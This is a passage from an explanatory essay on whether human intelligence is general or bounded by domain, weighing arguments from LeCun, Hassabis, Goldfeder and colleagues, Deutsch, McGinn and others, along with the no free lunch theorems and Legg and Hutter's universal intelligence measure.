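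This is very close to Chollet's position, and the paper acknowledges that its definition resembles his. It objects mainly to his wording, since it treats "general in a limited sense" as a contradiction, but it also rejects his use of human performance as the standard for progress. The charge of circularity applies most strongly to people who treat human generality as a discovery. Chollet openly chose a human scope, so he can't be accused of hiding that assumption.

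Despite their shared conclusion, Goldfeder and colleagues also differ from Cosmides and Tooby on whether knowledge of a domain has to be built in. They agree with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that AI methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on knowledge of a domain. They say a protein-folding program may need less and less built-in knowledge of proteins but will still benefit from working only on proteins. Evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides and Tooby make the stronger claim that the knowledge itself has to be built in.

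### Why specialists might win

Goldfeder and colleagues draw on ecology to argue that evolution produced specialists. An organism with traits suited to many environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them. Improving its performance in one niche often makes it worse in another, so selection tends to favour a close fit to local conditions.

That reasoning works best when conditions are stable. If an animal's surroundings keep changing, the ability to adapt may be worth more than a close fit to past surroundings, and Chollet thinks this is largely why evolution favours adaptability. People also live in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic, so they are a poor example of a species adapted to one niche.

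The paper also makes a computational argument. Planning is a large part of what people mean by being able to do anything, and computer scientists have proved that standard planning problems are intractable in the worst case. A planner that deals only with certain environments and goals can exploit their regularities and avoid the worst cases. Human biases, genes and surroundings narrow the problem in this way, which helps explain how people manage to plan at all. But the proofs apply to machines as well, so every planner has a reason to specialise.

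### Blind spots

Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that LeCun, speaking at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, said people think they are general because they can only imagine problems they can understand. On his account, they can't notice the problems they are unable to conceive of.

He gave a more interesting version in an older interview, published as AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. A physicist can describe a container of gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, but a full description would give the position and momentum of every molecule. Physicists call the missing information entropy, and people feel the energy of the untracked motion as heat. LeCun suggests that this motion might contain strong patterns that human minds are not built to perceive.

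This argument gives a good reason to distrust the feeling of being general. But it applies to any mind, whatever its real range, so it doesn't show that there are important problems people cannot grasp. People also discover some of their blind spots. Goldfeder and colleagues use the example of bats, which can echolocate far better than humans, but humans discovered this and built sonar.

### Moravec's paradox

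Computers give people another way to check their impressions of which tasks are hard. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. An adult can walk across a cluttered room without conscious effort, but engineers have struggled for decades to make robots do it well. People take years to learn to play chess well, and computers have long played it better than anyone.

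Goldfeder and colleagues explain this by evolution. Walking and seeing feel simple because survival depended on them and natural selection refined them thoroughly, whereas survival never depended on chess. LeCun, who often compares robots with cats, still saw no robot in February 2026 that could match a cat in basic physical understanding and control, as distinct from reasoning.

The paradox is good evidence that human abilities are uneven and that people are poor judges of how much computation a task involves. It is less useful for finding a boundary on what people can learn. People do learn chess and calculus, and a mind that can learn almost anything slowly could still find them hard.

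### Magnus Carlsen and chess

In the paper's most provocative example, Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. In their view, people are bad at chess, and Carlsen is much less bad at it than the rest of us. Programmers can now write a program that plays far better than he does without much difficulty, so surpassing him cannot be especially hard computationally.

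LeCun argues that playing chess well involves exploring a tree of possible moves. Each move allows several replies, and each reply allows several more, so the number of positions quickly becomes enormous. People explore this tree slowly and cannot hold much of it in memory. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that it is remarkable that people invented chess at all.

"Objectively good" is hard to apply here, because comparing Carlsen with a computer is still a relative judgement, and he is astonishing compared with any other animal. The comparison with a computer also considers only final skill, whereas Chollet's measure of intelligence gives less credit for skill that took more practice.

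Another problem with using chess to show that human intelligence is bounded by domain is that the limits involved apply across domains. A small memory and a slow search would hold people back in any task that needs a large search, including the route planning and equation solving that LeCun also mentions. These limits on mental resources don't stop people from learning chess to a respectable standard. Evidence of a domain boundary would be a kind of task at which people made little or no progress, even though it demanded no more memory or speed than tasks they handle well.

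### LeCun's counting argument

LeCun made his most ambitious argument in a post on X in December 2025, during his exchange with Hassabis. He tried to show by counting, rather than by examples, that a brain can perform only a negligible share of all possible visual tasks.

Start with an eye that has three nerve fibres, each of which is either on or off. It can send 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different patterns to the brain. Now define a task as a rule that answers yes or no to every pattern, such as "are at least two fibres on?" There are two possible answers for each of the eight patterns, so the number of different rules is 2^8, or 256. Mathematicians call such rules Boolean functions. With n fibres there are 2^n patterns and 2^(2^n) functions, which grows extremely fast:

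| Fibres | Patterns | Yes-or-no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^(10^6) | 2^(2^(10^6)) |

The last row is LeCun's estimate for one human eye, whose optic nerve has about a million fibres. The number of patterns has 301,030 digits, and the number of functions is 2 raised to the number of patterns.

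Next he limits what the brain can do. A brain with five bits of memory has 2^5 = 32 possible settings. If each setting makes it compute one function, it can compute at most 32 of the 256 functions of three fibres, or one in eight. With four fibres, it can compute at most about one in 2,000 functions.

A human brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. LeCun allows 32 bits to describe each one, which makes 3.2 × 10^15 bits. The brain therefore has at most 2^(3.2×10^15) settings and can compute at most that many functions, which is an extremely small fraction of 2^(2^(10^6)).

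Real nerve signals are not simply on or off, and 32 bits per synapse is a guess, but even multiplying the brain's capacity by a billion would make no visible difference to the result. The argument does depend on the double exponent in the number of possible functions. In the interview from AI Podcast Clips, LeCun gives that number as two to the power of one million, which is really the number of patterns. With that figure the argument would fail, because the brain's limit of 2^(3.2×10^15) is far larger than 2^(10^6).

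### Every machine fails the same test

The count has a weakness as an argument about people in particular, because the same kind of limit applies to any physical computer. To be able to compute any function, a system needs one bit of memory for each possible input pattern. The brain's 3.2 × 10^15 bits would be enough for 51 fibres, or roughly a black-and-white picture 7 pixels by 7. A computer that stored one bit in every atom of the observable universe, about 10^80 bits, could handle 265 fibres, enough for a picture 16 pixels by 16.

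So the largest machine anyone could imagine building would also compute only a negligible share of the functions of a million fibres. If that makes people "ridiculously specialized", as LeCun puts it, then any machine we could build is too. Goldfeder and colleagues agree, calling universal generality a myth in practice and citing the no free lunch theorem against definitions that require it.

The count also cannot rank minds by how general they are. Doubling the number of synapses would square the maximum number of functions a brain could compute, but the share of all possible functions would still be practically zero. A person and an octopus therefore get almost the same score, although MIRI had good reason to say that people solve a far broader problem. Almost all the functions in the count also have no pattern, so the shortest way to describe one is to list its answer for every input.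 Nobody could generalise on such a task, because the answers already seen would give no information about the rest.

The argument does rule out a brain that is general in the sense of being ready to learn every possible function. A brain that learns quickly must favour some functions over others. LeCun uses a separate thought experiment to show what the human brain favours. A surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and inserts a device that connects every fibre to a randomly chosen destination. The scrambling never changes, so all the information still reaches the brain. LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people.

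His reason is that nerve cells in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours. This works well in ordinary life because neighbouring points in a scene usually belong to the same thing. After the operation, neighbouring points would arrive far apart, at cells that are not connected to each other. A learner that made no assumptions about which inputs belong together would do equally well with either arrangement.

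Nobody has performed this operation, and LeCun may underestimate how far an infant's brain could rewire itself. But the thought experiment is a better argument for specialisation than the count, because it concerns a task with plenty of structure and a feature of real brains that some other learners lack. The specialisation may be quite mild, though. Neighbouring points are related in forests, in factories and on the Moon, so a brain that relies on this would still be suited to almost any place a person could look at.

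### How much of the dispute is about words

In the same post, LeCun conceded that his disagreement with Hassabis was largely about vocabulary. He objects to using "general" to mean "human-level", and in the older interview he was happy with "human-level intelligence" as a replacement. Someone could accept that change without changing their beliefs about what people can do.

Goldfeder and colleagues think the word still matters because it names the goal of a whole field. If researchers believe that humans are general, they may try to copy humans and overlook useful tasks that humans can't do. The paper therefore proposes a different goal.

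They also make a factual claim that definitions alone cannot settle. They say that people are incapable of adapting "at a high level" to many tasks outside the range that evolution prepared them for. Chess is enough to prove this if a high level means matching the best machine. But if it means becoming competent after a reasonable amount of practice, chess is a counterexample, and they would need to find structured tasks that people cannot learn to do even passably well.

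## The view that human intelligence is general without a fixed boundary

In his reply to LeCun, Hassabis admired the invention of chess but also wrote, according to The Decoder, that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general". Hassabis was Google DeepMind's chief executive at the time. Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) reports that he became its chair in August 2026. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute the same objection to Elon Musk.

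### General and universal intelligence

Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. An adult who has never touched a violin will play it badly, but we can infer very little from that about how she would play after ten years of lessons. Hassabis does not claim that people are universally intelligent, which Goldfeder and colleagues, following Legg and Hutter, define as acting intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate.

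Hassabis accepts the lesson of the no free lunch theorem that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of thing it learns. He thinks his claim still holds, because a learner can favour some tasks and still be able to learn the others.

His evidence is that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, developed science and built the Boeing 747. These achievements are hard to explain if people adapt well only to the kinds of task they evolved for. Foragers did not need to understand lift or the strength of aluminium, and the first aircraft designers had to work out for themselves what their task was.

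But a list of successes can't prove that there is no boundary, because it leaves out the problems nobody can solve. Culture and tools may also deserve much of the credit, since no single person could build a 747. Hassabis draws on the theory of computation to support his stronger claim.

### Turing completeness

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine. Noema's *AI Is Evolving* explains it as a head that moves left or right along a tape, reading, erasing and writing symbols according to a set of rules. Turing modelled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper.

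A machine that adds one to a binary number needs only two rules. It starts at the right-hand digit:

- on a 1, write 0 and move one place to the left;
- on a 0 or a blank, write 1 and stop.

Given 1011, which is eleven in binary, the machine changes the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1. It stops at 1100, which is twelve.

This machine can only add one. Turing also designed a universal machine, which reads another machine's rules from its tape and carries them out. Its owner can make it do something new by writing different rules on the tape, without changing the machine. People now call such rules a program. A system is Turing-complete if it can run every possible program, given enough time and memory.

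Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can. Some well-defined problems can't be solved by a Turing machine. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Hassabis's claim covers only what is computable, so these problems aren't counterexamples to it.

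Anyone with a pencil and enough paper and patience can follow a Turing machine's rules. Hassabis calls the brain an approximate Turing machine, and he says the same of AI foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many uses. The match is only approximate because real brains and computers have finite memory.

Two Turing-complete machines may differ in speed and memory, but with enough of both they can compute exactly the same things. If minds are like this, human intelligence is not bounded by domain, and no kind of task is beyond people in principle. They would be limited only by time, memory and data, as they are at chess.

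Hassabis and LeCun can both be right about the mathematics, because LeCun counts visual tasks for a brain with fixed memory, whereas Hassabis allows the memory to grow.

### Running a program, finding one and understanding it

A person who carried out one step a second without stopping would need about 32,000 years to finish a program that takes 10^12 steps. If they wrote one line for each step, with 50 lines to a sheet, the stack of paper would be about 2,000 kilometres high. If they made one mistake in every 10,000 steps, they would make 100 million mistakes. A computer that does a billion steps a second would finish in about 17 minutes.

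Goldfeder and colleagues use limits like these to answer Hassabis. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, but they think it would make little difference if they were, because people have finite time, memory and attention and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". This is a fair reply about an unaided brain, but it is less convincing about a person who can wait 17 minutes for a computer.

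A faster computer doesn't help someone who has no program to run. Someone who knows only that the right program is 100 bits long, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, has 2^100 candidates to test. A computer that tests a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years to test them all.

People don't search this blindly, because they have priors. But a brain whose priors favoured the wrong ideas might never find the right one in practice, even if it could easily run the program once somebody supplied it. A Turing-complete mind could therefore still be bounded by domain. Hassabis himself regards finding ideas as the harder part of science. He said in February 2026 that coming up with the right question and hypothesis was much harder than solving a conjecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*.

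Taken literally, the claim that one learner could learn anything computable is also false, even if the learner has unlimited resources. For any learner that follows a definite procedure to predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a program that runs a copy of the learner and always prints the opposite of its prediction. The resulting sequence is computable because the learner's procedure is, yet the learner gets every digit wrong, however many it has seen.

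If the brain is a Turing machine, the same construction works against any brain that has only the sequence to learn from. This is a minor limitation, because the sequence is contrived and a different learner could easily predict it. But it does show that being able to run every program doesn't imply being able to learn every program.

Hassabis also allows his general learner as much data as it needs, which leaves out most of what Chollet means by intelligence, the ability to learn efficiently from limited data. The network in Chollet's rocket example, with its millions of trial launches, could still be general in Hassabis's sense. In the same February remarks, Hassabis pointed out that the brain can understand things without taking in the whole internet. This efficiency is good evidence of generalisation, but Turing completeness doesn't explain it, because the Game of Life, a grid of squares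 that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, is also Turing-complete and doesn't learn.

A person can also run a program without understanding what it does. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and following English instructions for answering Chinese messages. His answers may be perfect, but he doesn't know what any of them mean. Some critics reply that the man and the instructions together understand Chinese, but even if they are right, the man himself still doesn't understand it.

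A language model that used 500 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would need roughly 10^12 additions and multiplications to produce one word or part of a word. A person could spend 32,000 years doing this arithmetic by hand and still not understand why that word was a good choice.

However, people can sometimes understand a result without following every step. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians can understand why checking those cases is enough, but nobody can hold all the checks in mind, and some mathematicians disliked the proof for that reason.

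Turing's work therefore supports a limited version of Hassabis's claim, that a person who already has the program and has unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation. It leaves open whether people could find the programs they need and whether they would understand the results.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to explain anything that can be explained.

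He bases this on what he calls the jump to universality, in which a gradually improving system suddenly gains enormous reach. Writing is one of his examples. A script with a separate sign for each word can grow for centuries, but it still has no way to write a word that lacks a sign. An alphabet can write every word in the language, including words that nobody has coined yet. The universal computer is another example. (Deutsch's universality is relative to a domain, such as words or computations, so it differs from Chollet's.)

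Deutsch thinks human minds made a jump of this kind. In his view, people explain things by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and they aim for explanations that fit the observations and are hard to vary. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Persephone must spend part of each year in the underworld. A story about a different god would explain winter just as well. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, is much harder to vary. Unlike the myth, it also implies that the southern hemisphere has summer when the north has winter.

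This account fills part of the gap in the Turing argument, because someone who can criticise and improve a guess doesn't have to test every possible program. But a method that improves guesses may still be unable to reach some solutions. A review of Deutsch's book on the website Fourmilab likens conjecture and criticism to variation and selection. Natural selection has worked that way for billions of years, yet no animal is known to have evolved radio communication.

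Deutsch thinks Turing completeness is not enough to make something an explainer, since an ordinary laptop is a universal computer and explains nothing. He guesses that any true AI would be a person in his sense and would arrive by a jump, so chatbots would not get closer to it by getting better at imitating people. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his view that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". If so, people could come to understand anything that an alien or machine could understand.

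The comparison with alphabets also reveals a weakness. We can tell that an alphabet covers every word in a language because we know what spoken words consist of. Turing could show that his machine was universal because he had an exact definition of the machines it had to imitate. Nobody has an equally exact account of what explanations consist of, so nobody can show that the human mind can produce all of them.

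The track record is also fairly short. The physicist Michael Berry (2011), reviewing Deutsch's book, says Deutsch believes that the potential for unlimited creativity has arisen only once, through a process that began in the Enlightenment. People had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before that. A Stone Age observer would have had little reason to guess that people could explain the stars, so we should be cautious about inferring a permanent limit from what people have failed to do so far.

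### Whether a limit would be supernatural

Deutsch also argues against the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If this means that human brains are too slow or have too little memory, Deutsch replies that people can use computers, as they have long used paper. He quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

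Or there might be things that people could not understand even with such help. Deutsch replies that this is another way of claiming that the world is not explicable, which he calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He says that anyone prepared to believe in a realm that only superhumans could explain might as well have kept the myth of Persephone.

Deutsch's point about tools is a good answer to the claim that a small memory is enough to bound human intelligence, but it is less clear how far the point extends. Fourmilab's review includes "our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among the possible tools. If people could reach some explanation only by creating minds cleverer than their own, it would be odd to say that they had understood it themselves.

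A more serious problem with the charge of supernaturalism is that something can be beyond human explanation without being beyond all explanation. Chimpanzees can't explain electrons, for example, but electrons are not supernatural. Deutsch can answer that people, unlike chimpanzees, have made the jump to universality and that there is no higher level to reach, but he would then be assuming the human universality he is trying to defend.

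He also uses the word "supernatural" more broadly than most people. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Horgan asked him whether our universe might be a simulation created by super-intelligent aliens, and Deutsch rejected the idea as supernatural. Many people would call it far-fetched but would still regard aliens with computers as part of nature.

The science journalist John Horgan had already criticised Deutsch in *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, published in Scientific American. He called the hope that science will keep making the world more comprehensible wishful thinking that had turned into delusion. That seems too harsh, given how much science has already explained, but past success doesn't guarantee that this progress will continue indefinitely.

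### Problems, mysteries and cognitive closure

The idea that human minds cannot answer some questions is much older than this dispute. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. He thought that the same innate structure that lets people build rich theories from very little evidence also makes other theories inaccessible to them.

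Chomsky has used the example of a rat in a maze where the correct turns follow the prime numbers. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but he thinks they will never learn this one because they can't form the concept of a prime. If he is right, the rat's intelligence is bounded by domain, because the rule can be stated in one sentence and more speed or practice wouldn't help the rat learn it.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor called a mind epistemically bounded if its organisation significantly limits the beliefs it can entertain. He thought any plausible psychology would imply that human minds are bounded, because every such theory includes some built-in mental structure.

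The philosopher Colin McGinn gave a more exact definition in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if it cannot come to grasp it through its ways of forming concepts. A monkey may be able to grasp things a rat cannot, and a person may be able to grasp things a monkey cannot, such as the property of being an electron. McGinn insists that closure is a limit of the mind and does not make the property any less real or natural. This answers a charge that Deutsch made in a book more than twenty years later.

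McGinn's main candidate for something closed to human understanding is the link between the brain and consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain accounts for conscious experience, but he doubts that people can ever grasp it. People can observe their experiences through introspection, but not how those experiences depend on the brain.

McGinn also considers how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, which a complete theory would explain. He thinks nobody could understand that explanation without knowing what the experience is like, and he holds that people can't form a concept of a kind of experience they don't have.

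Diana Pérez points out that McGinn's case for closure depends partly on a modular picture of the mind, so anyone who doubts that picture has less reason to accept closure. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that a psychological limit need not put the true theory out of reach. For example, nobody can picture curved four-dimensional spacetime, but physicists have a theory of it that they use to make accurate predictions. Similarly, people might one day have a correct theory of consciousness and still find it baffling.

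Daniel Dennett replied to all three in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He noted that a monkey isn't puzzled by electrons because it can't understand even the question, whereas people do understand questions about consciousness and free will. Chomsky's own work suggests that people can, in principle, understand an unlimited number of English sentences. The best short explanation of consciousness in plain English is among all the possible books in that language, and Dennett saw no reason why people couldn't understand it.

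McGinn's paper contains a possible answer to Dennett, which is that a mind may recognise a problem without being able to formulate the solution, as children often do. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, which could wonder why solid things behave as they do but could never form the idea of an atom. Dennett also makes understanding a book sound too much like understanding its sentences one by one, when a reader can understand every sentence and still not understand the book.

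The history of physics gives Deutsch and Dennett better support. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that people could never have a true science of matter, because perception limits their ideas of it. His reasoning was plausible, and McGinn admires it, but physicists later made enormous progress in understanding matter, and McGinn concedes that Locke seems to have been wrong. This doesn't refute McGinn's view of consciousness, but it suggests that people are poor judges of what they will never understand.

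McGinn himself calls the long failure to explain consciousness suggestive but "scarcely conclusive", since people may fail to solve a problem for centuries only because it is very hard. Rats are easier to judge, because the experimenter knows the rule of the maze and can see that they are missing it. Experimenters can test people in a similar way on a small scale, by having a computer generate puzzles from a short hidden rule and watching whether anyone finds it.

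## Which tasks should count when generality is measured

An experimenter who uses a computer to generate puzzles must decide which hidden rules the puzzles can have. If the computer draws equally on every possible rule, no solver will do better than chance, but if it uses only rules that people find natural, people will seem to have no limits. Much of the dispute about human intelligence comes from a similar choice about which tasks to count. LeCun counts every possible function, Hassabis counts everything computable, and Chollet counts tasks that matter to people.

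### The no free lunch theorem

David Wolpert published the no free lunch theorem for machine learning in the 1990s. In 1997 he and William Macready published a version for search, where an algorithm looks for the input that gives the best result. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) summarises both theorems as showing that all algorithms perform equally well if every problem is equally likely.

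Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, and a learner has to predict whether it will be tasty. These three features give eight kinds of bowl, written 000 to 111, where 1 stands for hot, bright or reeking and 0 for the opposite. There are 2^8 = 256 possible rules about which kinds are tasty, the same number LeCun counted for an eye with three nerve fibres.

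Suppose a learner has tasted 000, 110 and 101. Each of the other five kinds could still be tasty or not, so 2^5 = 32 rules fit what it knows. Whatever it predicts about those five, its results across the 32 rules will be as follows:

| Correct predictions out of five | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 |

The average is 2.5 out of five, or 50 per cent. A learner that looks for patterns does no better than one that tosses a coin, whatever the first three bowls tasted like.

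Now suppose the learner knows that taste depends on at most one feature. Only eight rules are left, and each predicts a different set of results for the three bowls:

| Which bowls are tasty | 000 | 110 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| All | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hot ones | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cold ones | Yes | No | No |
| Bright ones | No | Yes | No |
| Dull ones | Yes | No | Yes |
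| Reeking ones | No | No | Yes |
| Ones that don't reek | Yes | Yes | No |

Three bowls are therefore enough to identify the rule, and the learner can predict the other five perfectly.

A learner that always assumes a one-feature rule gets everything right for 8 of the 256 rules but averages about 48.4 per cent on the other 248. One of those 248 is the rule that a bowl is tasty if it has an odd number of the three features. None of the three bowls the learner tasted has an odd number, so it concludes that oatmeal is never tasty and is wrong about four of the remaining five. The odd-number rule is easy to state, and a learner that expected it would have made no mistakes.

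### What the theorem does and doesn't prove

The theorem shows that learning needs assumptions, because any set of examples fits many rules that disagree about everything else, but it doesn't show that every kind of task needs its own assumptions. A more flexible learner could try one-feature rules first without ruling out other rules. After three bowls it would also conclude that oatmeal is never tasty, but if it then tasted bowl 100 and liked it, it would know that no one-feature rule was correct and could try a more complicated one.

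Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue against universal generality. They restate it in terms of energy, arguing that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it. This assumes that the system divides its energy equally and that learning one task doesn't help with another. A system could instead put half its energy into one task, a quarter into the next and so on, and what it learned about objects or arithmetic could be useful in thousands of tasks.

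The theorem's even average is also hard to defend as a description of the world. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, describe people who have seen a blue sky for a thousand years. If every possible sequence of colours is equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same criticism, citing earlier work showing that the even average amounts to assuming a universe where nobody can learn anything. Knowing that all learners are equal in such a universe is not very informative.

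Wolpert replies that he uses the even average as a tool for comparing algorithms and never claimed that all problems are equally likely. He adds that showing only that some problems are more likely than others doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use, because for every weighting of the problems that favours one algorithm, another favours its rival.

Wolpert compares cross-validation, in which a researcher tests several learning methods on held-back data and chooses the one that does best, with anti-cross-validation, in which the researcher chooses the one that does worst. The two do equally well on new cases when their results are averaged evenly over all problems. Wolpert doubts that any scientist would prefer anti-cross-validation, but he says nobody has formalised the assumption that makes cross-validation better.

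Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert misplaces the burden of proof and must himself justify treating all problems, or all ways of weighting them, as equally likely. They defend a weaker conclusion that doesn't need an average: any learner that uses only data fails in some situation where another learner succeeds. The odd-number rule is an example.

They also argue that many standard algorithms take as input both data and a model containing the user's assumptions about the problem. A statistician might give the same algorithm one model for oatmeal and another for house prices. Theorists can then prove that the algorithm does well if the model is right, without claiming that it does well in every possible world.

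The obvious objection is that the model needs justifying. If the justification comes from past experience, it relies on further assumptions, and those need justifying too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this regress is a problem, but they think it is closer to how scientists work, since scientists question particular assumptions rather than defend one enormous assumption about nature.

Their distinction helps in thinking about people, who can also change their assumptions. If a cook tells the taster that only smell matters, the taster will need far fewer bowls. A person's range would then depend on which models they could think of or accept from someone else, and the theorem doesn't limit those.

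### Whether one preference for simplicity is enough

Some researchers think the single assumption that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones could work across almost every domain. Here a pattern is simple if a short program can produce it, which is the same idea of complexity Chollet uses in his formula.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that if simpler problems are more likely in this sense, some learner can beat chance on average. They say the advantage may be tiny and call the result "extremely weak". They proved a stronger result for a learner that always chooses the simplest rule that fits its examples, provided the rule it has to learn is fairly simple and the examples are well chosen.

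Their own example shows why the choice of examples matters. The inputs are the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and the right answer is always the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings is shown the answer 0 every time. The simplest rule that fits is that the answer is always 0, which is wrong for all eight unseen strings. If the examples were chosen by coin tosses, the learner would very probably find the right rule. A preference for simplicity is therefore least reliable when new cases differ systematically from old ones, and broad and extreme generalisation require coping with such differences.

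Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for evidence that real data are simple in this sense. If a network predicts a dataset's labels well, a computer can store the network and a list of corrections in less space than the labels alone would need. They were able to compress the labels this way for most of the datasets they tried, whereas randomly chosen labels can almost never be compressed much.

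Goldblum and colleagues also trained networks designed for photographs on tables of data, including records of airline delays and clicks on adverts. They turned each row of a table into a small image with one pixel for each column. These networks are built to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated. The networks still did well, which the researchers attribute almost entirely to a preference for simple solutions.

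This experiment is a rough machine version of LeCun's thought experiment about an infant with a scrambled optic nerve. It suggests that a learner with a built-in preference for one kind of input can still learn from a very different kind. But LeCun claimed that the child would see less well than other people, and learning something useful from a table is a much lower standard than seeing normally.

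Language models also seem to be biased towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues gave versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability that the models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula got longer, and the bias towards simple sequences was stronger in larger models. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from its training text, but even untrained models with random parameters tended to produce repetitive strings.

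Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no free lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how much to build into a model. Their evidence gives good reason to doubt that each domain needs its own learner. However, they trained a new network for each table and tested it on other rows of the same table. In Chollet's terms, this is local generalisation, repeated over a wide scope. It shows that one method can learn many tasks, but not that a system that has learned some of them can handle an unfamiliar one.

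The datasets are not a random sample of the world's problems either. People collected them because they expected to find something useful, so the datasets may share a structure that people are good at noticing. Wolpert objects more generally that arguments from simplicity replace one assumption about which problems are likely with another. That is true, but it matters less if the new assumption is right about most of the problems anyone will meet.

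### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter made simplicity the basis of a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent that acts in an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The total reward in any environment can't exceed 1. An agent's universal intelligence is a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

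universal intelligence = sum of 2^(−K) × expected total reward

K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter couldn't give them all equal weight. They gave simpler ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

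IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does well in only one environment, and that environment is fairly complex. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher by learning simple patterns in many environments. An agent that remembers its last two moves would do better still, since it could succeed in a game that rewards the player only for switching between "up" and "down".

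Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would do. They expect people to exploit very simple environments, but note that much of the brain processes information from human senses and is therefore "quite specialised". They suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind people.

*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises this weighting for counting the simplest problems very heavily. A person could fail at a whole domain of complicated tasks and lose almost nothing from their score, so the measure is a poor way to look for a boundary on human intelligence. The weighting also weakens Goldfeder and colleagues' objection that no finite system could have strong ability in so many environments, because an agent could get a good score, though certainly not a perfect one, by mastering a small number of simple environments.

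A complex task can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that is too intricate to predict but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Their measure of intelligence gives this environment little weight because it is complex.

A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the reference machine, the computer that runs it. Gurevich made a similar objection to Chollet's generalisation difficulty. Suppose a new reference machine produces the game of chess from the one-digit program "1", and runs any program from the old machine if a 0 is added to the front. Every other environment now needs at most one extra bit, but chess has a weight of 2^(−1), or a half. If winning at chess earns nearly the maximum reward, Deep Blue now scores higher than every agent that can't play chess.

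Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later called the measure "entirely subjective" and showed that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI behave very badly. AIXI is a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that simpler environments are more likely. It cannot be run on a real computer. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AIXI gets the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same reference machine.

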